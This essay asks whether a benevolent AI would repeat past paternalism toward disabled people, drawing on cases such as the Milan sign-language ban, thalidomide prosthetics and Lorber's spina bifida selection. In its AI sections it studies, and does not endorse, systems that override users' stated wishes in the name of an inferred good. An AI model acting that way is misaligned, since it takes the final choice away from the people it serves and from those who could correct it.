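# Would a benevolent AI repeat the paternalist errors made about disabled people?

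## The two explanations and what each predicts about AI

In 1880, 164 delegates to an international congress on the education of deaf people met in Milan and voted to ban sign language from schools and teach deaf children through speech alone. They believed that speech would prepare the children for life among hearing people. According to the World Federation of the Deaf's *Vancouver 2010* (2010), only a few delegates opposed the resolution, and schools then purged their deaf teachers and administrators, even at schools that deaf people had founded. In July 2025, participants in the same series of congresses renounced the vote and, in the World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025), blamed the Milan resolutions for "profound and long-lasting harm", including generations of deaf children who grew up deprived of language.

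Doctors, teachers and officials made many decisions of this kind for disabled people during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Many meant well, but later generations judged much of what they did a serious mistake. Why they went wrong now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers want to train AI systems to promote people's long-term good. If the experts went wrong through prejudice and ignorance, a system that has learned from disabled people's own accounts might avoid their mistakes. But a kind and well-informed system with the same power might repeat the pattern if the experts went wrong because disabled people had no way to stop them.

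### Paternalism, consultation and veto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism by three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever acts does so only because they believe it will do the person good. The second condition covers people who never learn of the act as well as people who object to it. The third excludes a hospital director who locks a ward to save on staff, even if the hospital claims to do it for the patients' good.

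Ableism is prejudice or discrimination that treats disabled people or their lives as worth less. It often occurs alongside paternalism. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) describe help based on the assumption that disabled people need saving or tutoring just because they are disabled. Testimony is what disabled people themselves report about their lives, wishes and treatment.

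A benevolent optimizer is an agent that sincerely aims at people's good, estimates what would serve it, and acts on that estimate. A conscientious doctor can be one. Whether a machine can be sincere is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues prefer the term "robot-mediated" paternalism because robots form no intentions of their own and people design what they do. The comparison with the experts holds as long as the system chooses its actions by their estimated benefit to the person.

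A veto is the affected person's power to stop or reverse a decision. In an article in ThisAbility (2025), a robotics researcher recounts that some wheelchair users put spikes on the handles of their chairs so that strangers cannot push them without asking. The spikes work whether or not the stranger is considerate, and the user doesn't have to persuade anyone first. Contestation is broader, but unlike a veto, it can fail. It includes any challenge, organized or individual, that affected people make to a decision through appeal, lawsuit, protest or refusal.

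Consultation gives people a say but leaves the decision with someone else. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorted the ways US anti-poverty and urban programs involved poor residents into eight rungs. On the informing and consultation rungs, residents could hear and speak but had no assurance that officials would heed them. On the placation rung, they could sit on committees and advise, but officials kept the right to decide. Residents could bargain only from the partnership rung upward, and at the top they held most of the seats or ran the program themselves. At one meeting in New Haven, officials presented a proposal that residents had played no part in writing. They then asked for a show of hands on whether people favored a health clinic, which an observer likened to asking who favors motherhood.

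Consultation can still correct planners' false beliefs. Arnstein reports that professional planners in Denver assumed residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash welfare checks. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. These planners meant well and changed course after hearing testimony, and Arnstein mentions no veto.

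### The information explanation

Denver is a small example of the information explanation. According to this explanation, non-disabled experts harmed disabled people because they held false beliefs about disabled lives. Stigma produced many of those beliefs and then protected them, because experts either never gathered disabled people's testimony or did not believe it. Their decisions would have been kind had the beliefs been true. It also implies that if the same experts had held accurate beliefs and kept all their powers, most of the harm would not have happened.

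There is good evidence that people held false beliefs about disability. For most of its history, the view that disability is very bad for a person was "more often assumed than defended", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). This assumption contributed to decisions to deny life-saving treatment to infants with Down syndrome and to health systems valuing disabled lives less when they set priorities. Over the last fifty years, research and disabled people's testimony have persuaded most philosophers who write on the subject that a great many disabled people live rich lives, and that where they do not, poverty and discrimination are often the main causes. (Researchers call the gap between how disabled people rate their lives and what others expect the disability paradox.) The new information changed expert opinion, but it is less clear that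 it changed what institutions did. Disabled people were also organizing during those decades, so their new power may have helped change expert opinion too.

In the *Constitution of the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation* (1974), members of UPIAS, a British organization of disabled people, wrote that they already knew far better than any able-bodied expert what it was like to be poor, segregated and "done good to". Finkelstein, a founder of the union, complained that the British government had paid for a treatment meant to make disabled people "normal" without consulting their organizations. Yet he thought it a mistake to conclude that only disabled people can be experts on disability.

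The information explanation gives an optimistic prediction about AI. A system trained on millions of disabled people's reports would have the information the experts lacked, so it should make few of their mistakes. The remaining mistakes should occur mostly where testimony is scarce, for instance among people who do not speak or write, or where it is misleading. Arnstein gives an example of misleading testimony. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else was possible. She suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if free health insurance had been on offer. If this explanation is right, better data should fix both problems.

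### The structural explanation

According to the structural explanation, giving disabled people a veto would have prevented most of the harm, even if the experts' beliefs had stayed the same. Anyone who acts on estimates will be wrong about some people. A person who can refuse can stop the mistake even if the decider never understands it. Otherwise the mistake continues until the decider notices it, and a decider who hears no effective objection has little reason to look.

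The UPIAS constitution supports this reading too. It rejects any idea of experts "having the right to tell us how we should live", an objection to their authority that would stand even if their advice were excellent. It also opposes fixed times for getting into and out of bed, limits on visitors, and transfers to other institutions against the resident's will. The staff presumably knew, without surveying residents, that adults like to choose their own bedtime.

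A refusal gives experts information. If vetoes helped only for that reason, the structural explanation would reduce to the other one, and an AI with enough evidence from elsewhere could do without vetoes. The two explanations differ when the decider hears the refusal, takes it into account, and still concludes that the person would be better off overruled. Ghosh and colleagues invent a case that can be extended to this point. María, an older woman living alone, has had a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance. She refuses a nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew offers a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she does not want that either. She is at real risk of a second stroke. Even if Matthew had no prejudice and a perfect estimate of that risk, he and María would still disagree about whether she should accept the robot.

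Whether overriding María would be a mistake depends partly on what counts as her good. Matthew may be right if it consists of longer life and fewer falls, but he may be wrong, even when the robot works, if it includes running her own home. Defenders of the information explanation can include that wish in their estimate of her good, since a good listener would know about it. Defenders of the structural explanation answer that María then gets her way only while the estimate favors it. Philosophers call this kind of exposure to another's unchecked power domination. But a universal veto also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a decision, and they give dementia care as an example.

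The prediction for AI is therefore that a system trained on disabled people's reports would drop the crude errors, such as assuming that a life with paralysis must be miserable. But it would keep imposing its estimate on people whom the estimate doesn't fit, and on people who agree with the facts and still say no. More testimony would shrink the first group but do little for the second. A binding right of refusal would help both, even if the system learned nothing new.

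### Two rivals that would weaken both

Both explanations assume that the experts were trying to help, but the experts may have been serving budgets or institutions instead. UPIAS granted that some staff and volunteers did their best for residents, but held that the institution's basic function, looking after disabled people in batches, "systematically overwhelmed" their efforts. UPIAS's *Disability Challenge* went further, charging that a rival campaign, the Disability Alliance, had done little more than promote the interests of its "expert" leadership. That charge comes from one side of a bitter quarrel and should be discounted somewhat, but the point about institutions is harder to dismiss. Where it holds, the history contains less paternalism than it seems to and is little evidence of how a benevolent optimizer would behave. It would be better evidence about AI systems whose owners have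 budgets to protect.

The other rival explanation is that the experts were right by the standards and resources of their time. The best evidence for it again comes from UPIAS, which had every reason to deny it. Its constitution calls segregated facilities "progress in years past" and accepts that many physically impaired people could not at first have survived without residential institutions. On this account, the error was keeping the institutions after technology and public money had made life outside them possible. This is a fair defense of the early institutions, but it doesn't settle why they lasted so long, which ignorance or powerlessness could again explain. It also fits Milan badly, because schools with deaf teachers were already teaching in sign language in 1880, and the delegates voted to abolish this better option.

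### Observations that would separate them

| Observation | Favors | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Experts heard testimony, believed it, and overrode it | Structural | Experts who heard it and disbelieved it fit the information explanation |
| Well-informed experts without prejudice still erred | Structural | They may have had no better option at the time |
| A practice ended after new facts, with the same people in charge | Information | Protest may have forced the facts into view |
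| A practice ended after disabled people gained a veto, with no new facts | Structural | It may also have become too expensive |
| An AI predicts people's wishes well, and they still reject its decisions | Structural | They may distrust the system, or doubt that it predicts well |

Few historical cases can separate the two explanations, because stigma and powerlessness nearly always occurred together. Link and Phelan's definition of stigma, in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this, since it makes stigma "entirely contingent" on social, economic and political power. Psychiatric patients can call their clinicians pill pushers, for example, but the label does the clinicians no harm. If the definition is right, any group that others stigmatize is also a group that others have power over.

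The 1880 Milan vote against sign language fits both explanations. The World Federation of the Deaf's press release *Recognition by UNESCO Memory of the World* traces the loss of sign language in schools to stigma. The federation's 2010 statement calls the vote a decision "by educators, for Deaf People", which emphasizes who decided. The two explanations are hard to separate because the purge of deaf teachers removed the people who knew how signing pupils learned, who were also best placed to object from inside the schools.

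### Proposals to train AI for people's good

More than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that preventing harm is too modest an aim and that AI should also actively support human flourishing. It treats paternalism as a serious danger and distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. But it also calls for models that can resist a user's short-term preferences when these conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, when a system may go further and resist stated preferences in the name of a flourishing that it has inferred.

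They compare a good relationship to the one between a client and a lawyer or doctor, who knows more but leaves the final choice to the client. They call this "scaffolded autonomy". The model is attractive, but UPIAS was complaining about doctors who decided for their patients, so much depends on whether the client really has the final choice.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower request that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term well-being, because current training rewards whatever pleases the user in the next reply. In such a mode the assistant could act as a coach and push back, but it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it. One of their models of trustworthy guidance is a parent who does not grant a child's every request for candy. The comparison is awkward because the word paternalism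 comes from treating adults as parents treat children, as Suber (1999) notes in *Paternalism*. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people.

Both proposals therefore rely on something close to a veto, the remedy that the structural explanation recommends. A veto protects the person who controls the system's settings. Anderson and colleagues do not discuss disabled people, and for some disabled people a guardian, a care home or an insurer may choose the system and its settings. If someone else exercises the opt-in, other people still decide when a resident goes to bed, as they did in the situation UPIAS described.

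## Historical cases: what experts knew and who could refuse

How a practice ended is often the best evidence of what kept it going. If it ended after new findings, that favors the information explanation, while if ending it took a court order, that favors the structural explanation. Four practices left enough records to compare: institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, the confinement of psychiatric patients, artificial arms for children affected by the drug thalidomide, and the withholding of treatment from infants with spina bifida. Useful questions about each are whether testimony was available, whether the decision-makers were hostile or kind, whether the people affected could refuse, and what ended the practice.

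### Schools that became custodial institutions

In 1846 Massachusetts legislators called for a commission on people with intellectual disabilities, whom the law then called idiots. Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for blind people, chaired it. He opened an experimental school with state money in 1848, according to the introduction to J.G.W.'s *Instruction Of Idiots*, an 1849 article from a Quaker periodical. The school was a rescue by the standards of the day. The State of Minnesota's *The road to hell is paved with good intentions* quotes a speech that Howe presented to Congress for the reformer Dorothea Dix, who described people in chains and iron balls whose keepers beat them with rods.

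Howe meant to teach, and the founding laws in Massachusetts and New York excluded people with epilepsy or paralysis and avoided "custodial charges", meaning people who needed care more than lessons. By the time of the 1887 paper *Care and Training of Feeble Minded Children*, custodial residents had a prominent place in the institutions. The State of Minnesota's *Give them an asylum, with good and kind treatment* explains that enrollment grew after parents heard success stories, and finding room for everyone became a greater concern than teaching. By 1875 several states were building institutions that offered housing, meals and baths but little else.

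In an 1866 speech at Batavia, New York, where the state was building an institution for blind people, Howe warned against gathering disabled people together and separating them from everyone else. The states kept building institutions even though at least one leading expert had recognized the danger and said so in public. There was much less testimony from the residents themselves. Few of them could publish anything, and officials probably took the diagnosis as a reason not to ask them.

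David Rothman, a historian at Columbia University, thought that kindness was part of the problem. He was one of four contributors to *Doing Good: The Limits of Benevolence* (1978), who called themselves "children of the Progressive movement", according to Reason's *Doing Good* (1979), and so were criticizing their own side. Grob's *Doing Good and Getting Worse* (1979) reports Rothman's argument that American reformers between 1900 and 1920 thought of the state as a parent. They asked what poor, young or disabled people needed but ignored their rights. Because a parent and child supposedly want the same thing, the reformers saw no reason to protect clients from officials. Officials gained powers while their clients lost legal protections.

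Rothman's *Conscience and Convenience* (1980) developed this account for prisons, juvenile courts and mental hospitals. The reformers wanted to treat each person individually, which required discretion, so officials' judgment replaced fixed rules (Kirkus Reviews, 1980). The new practices began for reasons of conscience but lasted because they were convenient for one group or another. A superintendent with too many residents and too few staff could use the founders' discretion for purposes the founders never intended.

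Only part of this account applies to a benevolent AI. An AI that really kept its aim would not drift from conscience to convenience, though its owners might, but it would still have the discretion. The relevance of this history to AI therefore depends on whether the drift or the discretion did more of the damage. *Penal Reform and Progressive Ideology* (1981), a critical review of Rothman's book, describes the reforms as undone by the "indifference, lethargy and venality" of the people who carried them out. If that is right, much of the harm came from people who were not trying very hard to do good.

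In *Doing Good*, Ira Glasser and Willard Gaylin disagreed about the remedy. Glasser, who directed the New York Civil Liberties Union and had begun in social work for blind people, wanted the Bill of Rights to apply inside caring institutions. He also wanted outside organizations, loyal only to the clients, to enforce it, and officials to judge each program by the harm it might do instead of the good. Gaylin, a psychiatrist, replied in effect that some people will never be able to look after themselves and need something like a parent's compassion.

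Grob, a historian, thought the critics had their history wrong. Mental hospitals took in many old people because nobody else would. In 1920, nearly 18 percent of first admissions to New York's state hospitals were diagnosed with psychosis from senility or hardened brain arteries, and by 1940 nearly 31 percent were. One superintendent complained in 1900 that his hospital could not turn such patients away without causing ill feeling in their communities. Grob also denied that residents were powerless. A study of two institutions found that one of them, the Massachusetts School for the Feeble-Minded, changed its work as the needs of the people who came to it changed.

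The first point is a good defense of the hospitals, since it shows that staff often had no better option. The second is weaker, because a resident whose needs lead a school to add a custodial ward has influenced the school but still cannot leave the ward.

In the United States, lawsuits did much to end the large institutions. Senator Robert Kennedy publicly condemned conditions at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities, in 1965. Conditions were still bad enough in 1972 for parents to sue, in *New York State Association for Retarded Children v. Rockefeller*. The state accepted a consent judgment in 1975 and closed Willowbrook in 1987. Money mattered too, because from 1981 Congress let states spend federal Medicaid funds on support outside institutions. A lack of information does not easily explain the seven years between Kennedy's visit and the lawsuit,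 since the facts were already public. But the lawsuit came mainly from parents, and the residents never gained much power to refuse.

### Asylum patients who published

Psychiatric patients left more testimony. John Perceval, a young English gentleman, left Oxford, joined a religious circle whose members spoke in tongues, and began to hear voices. A doctor in Dublin had attendants tie him to a bed in a strait-waistcoat for days. Perceval published an account of his treatment anonymously in 1838 and a second volume under his own name in 1840.

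A medical reviewer took Perceval's books seriously in *A Narrative of the Treatment Experienced by a Gentleman* (1841). Perceval gave reasons for his behaviour that no attendant could have guessed. He struggled to get loose partly because he was thirsty and partly because he thought his family was waiting outside the window. He said nothing to the doctors because he thought one, reputedly a Unitarian, would never believe in supernatural voices, and the other looked stupid. The reviewer allowed for the unreliable memory of a man who had been insane but thought some passages were plainly true. He wrote that a patient's record of how treatment felt was "of the extremest value" and that doctors had never given such records enough attention. He then used Perceval's account to argue against tying patients down.

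Some doctors were already moving away from restraint. One of the other works under review was a report from John Conolly, who had stopped using mechanical restraints at the large Hanwell asylum near London in 1839. Conolly, who had full authority, had decided that restraint did harm, and a colleague cited a patient's testimony in support. His patients had gained no new right to refuse anything. The information explanation predicts this kind of change.

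But the reviewer complained that Perceval's family had left him at liberty for too long, and thought a lunatic house would have been much better than the company he was keeping. Perceval and the doctors never agreed about this. Perceval became honorary secretary of the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society, which tried to find and free people unjustly confined. In 1851 *An Appeal from Bethlehem* called him a kind man who rode his hobby "a little too hard" and doubted that anyone needed such a society. When he gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, *The Parliamentary Inquiry and Popular Notions Concerning the Treatment of Lunatics* mocked him for not having read all 378 pages of the earlier testimony.

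Even judges had trouble changing who went into asylums. In *Nottidge v. Ripley*, Lord Chief Baron Pollock said that asylums should discharge anyone who was insane but harmless. The commissioners in lunacy, the officials who supervised asylums, protested. *Baron Alderson's "Charge" against Private Lunatic Asylums* reported with approval that Pollock's "Utopian doctrine" had failed by 1852.

Medical writers therefore listened to Perceval on how doctors should treat patients but very little on who should decide whether to confine them. These are only a few medical journals' responses to one man, and some of the writers had a professional interest in asylums. Still, doctors could accept his evidence about restraint without giving up any authority.

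Elizabeth Packard campaigned to limit the power to commit people to asylums. In 1860 her husband, a minister with whom she had quarreled over religion, had her committed to the Illinois state asylum under a law that let husbands commit their wives without the evidence of insanity required in other cases. After her release, a jury declared her sane in 1864. She published accounts of her confinement and lobbied legislators, and in 1867 Illinois passed a law requiring a jury trial before commitment. No medical discovery prompted the change. Packard's books were testimony too, but they changed the law because she took them to legislators, who had power over the asylum's doctors.

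### Artificial arms for children affected by thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It damaged embryos, and many of the children who survived had short or missing arms, legs or both. The doctors and engineers who tried to help them meant well. British clinics fitted the children with artificial limbs, in some cases at three to six months old, and later with arms powered by compressed carbon dioxide.

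The children mostly disliked the artificial arms. *The Acceptance and Rejection of Prostheses by Children* (Nichols, Rogers and colleagues, 1968) followed 21 children at an Oxford clinic for four years. Thirteen of them received 39 powered arm appliances between them, and the study recorded 27 rejections, apparently including cases where a child would wear the arms for half an hour with encouragement. Children over two rejected every unpowered arm. The most common reason for rejection was mechanical inefficiency, followed by the children's preference for their own limbs. They had become very skilled with their feet, mouths, chins and shoulders, and the artificial arm often got in the way while doing a cruder job.

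The clinicians' own report shows that they asked the children what they preferred, wrote it down and believed it. They warned colleagues never to treat a child who rejected the artificial arms as naughty or ungrateful. Yet they recommended "gentle insistence" on regular training until the child was old enough to decide, and called for better arms. They seem to have heard the children's testimony and carried on, but they had some reason to think better engineering might solve more of the problem, because acceptance rose from 25 to 75 percent when a powered hand replaced the hook, even though the hand might do less.

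Other therapists had worse information. In *Adapting to life as a thalidomide survivor*, Blue describes how Ed practiced eating with artificial arms at a hospital in Roehampton, London. He and the other children could not get the food to their mouths and were "starving hungry". When the therapist left the room, they took the arms off, ate with their hands or feet or straight from the plate, and put the arms back on. The therapist came back and praised them for doing so well.

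The two explanations are hard to separate in this story. The therapist lacked testimony, which fits the information explanation, but the testimony was missing because the children found it easier to hide their refusal than to state it. More observation of the same kind would have made the therapist more confident in a false belief. An AI that learned from such a clinic's records would have the same problem.

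Artificial legs turned out differently. Nichols and colleagues fitted 17 leg appliances on eight children, who accepted 13 at once, partly rejected one and totally rejected three. All eight eventually accepted some form of leg appliance. The same clinicians, with the same authority over children just as young, had guessed right, because even a crude leg helped a child stand and move about. A decision made for someone who cannot refuse can therefore be right, but a wrong one is harder to correct.

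The mistake of fitting artificial arms was fairly easy to correct because the arms work only if the child cooperates. Barry De Geest, a New Zealander whose doctors offered him hot artificial limbs with ugly hooks, "quickly rejected them", according to RNZ's *Barry De Geest*. The Science Museum Group's *Pair of prosthetic/artificial arms for a child living with thalidomide impairments, 1964* records that few people kept using artificial limbs as adults. The correction involved no court or legislature. Surgeons now agree with the children, and *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* (Vargesson, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the arms of the time did almost nothing to improve function. The pattern extends beyond thalidomide. Among children born without a forearm, 35 to 45 percent reject artificial ones, and those who wear them function no better than those who don't, according to research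 reviewed in *Opinions of Youngsters with Congenital Below-Elbow Deficiency*.

Children could take off artificial limbs they hated when the therapist left the room, but they could not undo surgery. Surgeons amputated parts of some children's limbs so that the artificial ones would fit. The Science Museum Group reports that the children had little say and that some still feel the trauma. Not all of them regret it. Blue describes Wendy, who lost her feet at seven, still uses artificial legs and found walking unaided liberating.

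### Lorber's criteria for infants with spina bifida

In the severe form of spina bifida, the spine fails to close early in pregnancy, leaving part of the spinal cord in a sac on the baby's back. The condition can paralyze the legs and affect the bladder and bowels, and fluid often builds up in the brain. Most babies born with it once died. *A Baby Named Louise* (Long, 2026) describes how a Sheffield team that included the surgeon Robert Zachary and the pediatrician John Lorber helped change that in Britain by operating within 48 hours of birth. A 1964 government note suggested that survival had risen from 33 percent to between 50 and 70 percent.

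Then Lorber changed his mind. In 1971 he published an analysis of 524 patients and argued that doctors should choose which newborns to treat. The warning signs included severe paralysis of the legs, severe fluid build-up, a badly curved spine and other major malformations. He thought too many survivors led lives of suffering, at great cost to their families and the community. In 1973 the health department encouraged doctors to consider selection.

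Some doctors who practiced "non-treatment" withheld only surgery, but others also gave sedatives that left babies too sleepy to ask for food. Zachary, who still wanted to treat almost every infant, wrote in 1977 that babies often received four doses of chloral hydrate a day, each eight times the amount a standard handbook recommended for sedation. The American pediatrician John Freeman noted that untreated babies did not die so quickly in his experience, and he blamed the British deaths on sedation and restricted feeding.

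The doctors could be very kind. Donald Garrow, who cared for a baby called Louise in 1978, had influenced the design of his hospital's baby unit, which had rooms for mothers to stay with their infants. Louise's parents first agreed to surgery on her back. After tests found little feeling in her legs, they and Garrow stopped treatment and added sedation to her bottles. She died at about three weeks old. Garrow wrote that letting a severely disabled baby die could be "a seemly and loving thing to do".

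Newborns could not testify or refuse. Older people with spina bifida could have told doctors about their lives, but they did not all say the same thing. Two took part as audience members in a 1979 television program about Louise. One called life with the condition "a living hell", and neither wanted a child with spina bifida to survive. Alison Davis, who also had it, watched the program and later campaigned against withholding treatment. Low opinions of disabled lives, which surveys later found among physicians too, were one reason doctors kept withholding treatment, though not the only one. The testimony of the two audience members would not have disproved those opinions.

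Parents formally had a veto. Lorber and a colleague reported in *Results of selective treatment of spina bifida cystica* (1981) that parents were fully informed at each step and fully supported selection. Long's evidence casts doubt on how much this meant. One couple recalled a doctor telling them that their son would never know them and that it was best for him to die. Shelly's parents were told that she would "be a vegetable", but they moved her to another hospital, where surgeons operated. Refusal worked for the few parents who mistrusted the prognosis, but others had no reason to refuse because all their information came from the doctor.

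Lorber's data could not easily show that he was wrong. Of the 120 infants in the 1981 report, 71 met the criteria for non-treatment, went untreated and died, so their outcomes gave no evidence of how they would have lived with treatment. Doctors could learn that only by treating infants whom Lorber would have turned away.

In *Spinal Dysraphism*, the American neurosurgeon David McLone describes such a study. Between 1975 and 1979, surgeons treated 100 children aggressively from birth without selecting them. Lorber's criteria did not predict how well the children would function. Lorber's selected survivors were no more able than the unselected group, and there were fewer of them. McLone is citing his own work, but the comparison bears directly on what Lorber claimed to know.

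A Cambridge study found worse outcomes among 117 infants whom surgeons treated without selection between 1963 and the early 1970s. According to *Prognosis of Open Spina Bifida* (1990), 41 percent died before their sixteenth birthday. Half of the survivors depended on a wheelchair, 30 percent had intellectual disabilities, and half could not live without help or supervision. These results support Lorber's view that survivors would often be severely disabled, but they do not show that he could predict which infants would be, or that the survivors would rather have died. Care also improved after most of them were born. McLone credits intermittent catheterization, a way of emptying the bladder with a tube, with nearly eliminating the kidney failure that had killed many children.

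Of the four cases, this one best supports the information explanation. Lorber's criteria were predictions, and outcome data undermined them even though the infants gained no power. But the data existed only because some surgeons had kept treating everyone. If Lorber's policy had been compulsory everywhere, there would have been no comparison group. A single AI system that made such decisions for every hospital could have the same effect.

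Law and technology also changed practice. In the United States, the Child Abuse Amendments of 1984 tied federal grants to state procedures for dealing with hospitals that withheld treatment from disabled infants. Britain passed no comparable law after the program about Louise, but prenatal screening helped cut live births with spina bifida in England and Wales from 677 in 1979 to 236 in 1986. More parents then faced the decision during pregnancy instead of after birth.

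### What ended each practice

| Practice | Findings | Courts and laws | Protest or refusal | Cost and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large institutions for people with intellectual disabilities | Abuses were public for years beforehand | Lawsuits forced changes | Mostly from parents | Federal money for outside support helped |
| Mechanical restraint in asylums | Doctors' experience, with some patient testimony | Played a small part at first | Perceval's books | Little sign of either |
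| Commitment without a hearing in Illinois | No new medical finding | 1867 jury law | Packard's campaign | Little sign of either |
| Artificial arms after thalidomide | Mostly confirmed the children's choice later | None | Children stopped wearing them | Unreliable parts added to rejection |
| Selective non-treatment of spina bifida | Undermined Lorber's criteria | 1984 law in the United States | Campaigners, and some parents | Better care and prenatal screening |

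Findings helped most when the experts were wrong about something they already wanted to know, such as whether restraint calmed patients or whether a newborn's paralysis predicted later ability. They helped less when the dispute was over who should decide. Packard and the Willowbrook parents won by going to people who could overrule the experts, which fits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory that societies learn morally through such challenges. The information and structural explanations may therefore each explain different mistakes.

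The Milan vote of 1880 is one of the disputes over who should decide. A few delegates opposed the ban on sign language, and the majority outvoted them.

Money for community support helped people leave institutions, but concern about cost had also made Lorber's argument attractive. Madeleine Simms, a British abortion-law campaigner, argued that debates about caring for disabled people should not take place in "a financial vacuum". A practice that ends because it is expensive could return when it becomes cheap, regardless of what people have learned about disabled people's lives.

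### Limits of the historical evidence

These cases are famous because they went wrong. A fair test would also count the times when experts overrode someone and were right, but historians of paternalism have less reason to collect those. Long mentions one possible example. The mother of Simon, a boy with cerebral palsy, told doctors after his birth not to keep him alive. They ignored her and fed him through a tube for three weeks. When he was three, she described him as adorable and very intelligent, though she still felt that the burden on parents was too great. The artificial legs are another example, and there may be many more that nobody wrote about because there were no complaints.

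There is also no case in which stigma was absent but experts kept their power. Thalidomide comes closest, since the public saw the children as victims of a drug company and wanted to make amends. Doctors and parents cared about the children but still wanted them to look normal. Blue reports that one girl received artificial "dolly" arms at six months so that she "wouldn't be unacceptable to look at" in her pram.

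Letting people contest decisions made about them also did harm. Packard's jury law protected sane people from being committed by their relatives, but it also put seriously ill people through public trials, and Illinois later allowed a medical commission to replace the jury. Rothman admitted that limits on officials' power could become an excuse for neglect.

The challenge to medical paternalism in Britain had a similar problem. By 1980 the British Medical Association's ethics handbook held that parents "must ultimately decide" whether doctors should treat severely malformed infants. That year the parents of John Pearson, a newborn with Down syndrome, did not want him to survive. His doctor, Leonard Arthur, gave him only water and painkillers, and he died. A jury acquitted Arthur in 1981. Parents had gained a say in decisions doctors once made alone, but John still had no power to refuse.

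## Surveys: what disabled people's own reports can and cannot tell a decision-maker

Lorber had to guess what life would be like for infants with spina bifida. Researchers have since asked many disabled adults about their lives, and the answers are the best evidence for the information explanation. An AI could also learn from such testimony. But disabled people disagree with one another, and someone who knows exactly how they rate their lives may still not know what to do for them.

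### How far off outsiders are

Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Of the 153 who answered, 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive. In a comparison group of 128 people with such injuries, 92 percent were glad to be alive. Only 17 percent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 percent of the injured group reported one. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, found that 82.4 percent of the 714 practicing US physicians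 they surveyed thought people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people.

Emergency staff treat people in the first hours after an injury, so their beliefs can affect who survives. In the 1994 survey, 41 percent of staff thought efforts to resuscitate people with severe spinal cord injuries were too aggressive, and 28 percent thought a patient's future quality of life should help determine treatment. Staff who wrongly expect misery may let patients die who would have been glad to live. Accurate figures could prevent some of those deaths even if patients gained no new power.

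The physician survey is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because the 82.4 percent combines physicians who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2023 literature review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people rate their own, and much lower with certain disabilities. Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. So physicians who answered "a little worse" were close to what disabled people report on average.

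The gap in the emergency survey is too wide to explain this way. Gerhart and Corbet (1995), in *Uninformed Consent*, compared how the staff saw themselves, how people with spinal cord injuries saw themselves, and how the staff expected to feel after such an injury.

| Percent who described themselves as | Staff, about themselves now | People with spinal cord injuries | Staff, imagining the injury |
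|---|---|---|---|
| A person of worth | 98 | 95 | 55 |
| Satisfied with themselves overall | 95 | 72 | 57 |
| Sometimes feeling useless | 50 | 73 | 91 |
| Sometimes feeling no good at all | 26 | 39 | 83 |

The injured people were less satisfied with themselves than the staff were, and more of them sometimes felt useless. So the staff were right to expect some loss, but they greatly overestimated it. However, the injured group included only survivors. People who refused treatment and died could not answer, and they might have given lower ratings.

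Reynolds (2021), in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, doubts that there is a paradox. Disabled people's ratings seem paradoxical only to someone who trusts non-disabled people's intuitions about disability, which Reynolds thinks are mistaken. People who imagine losing a leg tend to think about the amputation when they should think about the years afterwards. Psychologists have found similar errors well beyond disability. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, cite many studies in which people underestimated how well they would adapt to bad circumstances.

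### Reports that conflict

When outsiders guess badly, decision-makers can ask people with experience, but research on colostomies shows that this can produce two different answers. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had surgery to restore normal bowel function. They used the time trade-off, which measures how much life a person would give up to be healthy. Someone who thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten years with a colostomy gives the condition a score of 0.8.

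Former patients gave much lower scores than current patients, close to those of the public, most of whom had presumably never had a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients misremembered the experience and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. That is plausible, but it does not show that the current patients were right. Most people in both groups had lived both with and without a colostomy, though only the current patients had one when they answered. A decision-maker who wants to defer to experience would still have to choose between the two groups.

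Outsiders can also be too optimistic about a condition. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected people without pain to underestimate it because it has no clear outward sign. They found that pain patients scored pain lower than non-patients did. An AI that had learned to raise every pessimistic estimate would therefore make things worse for people with chronic pain. According to *It must be awful for them* (2006), patients may also see a larger difference between mild and severe conditions than other people do, in which case neither group simply rates conditions too high or too low.

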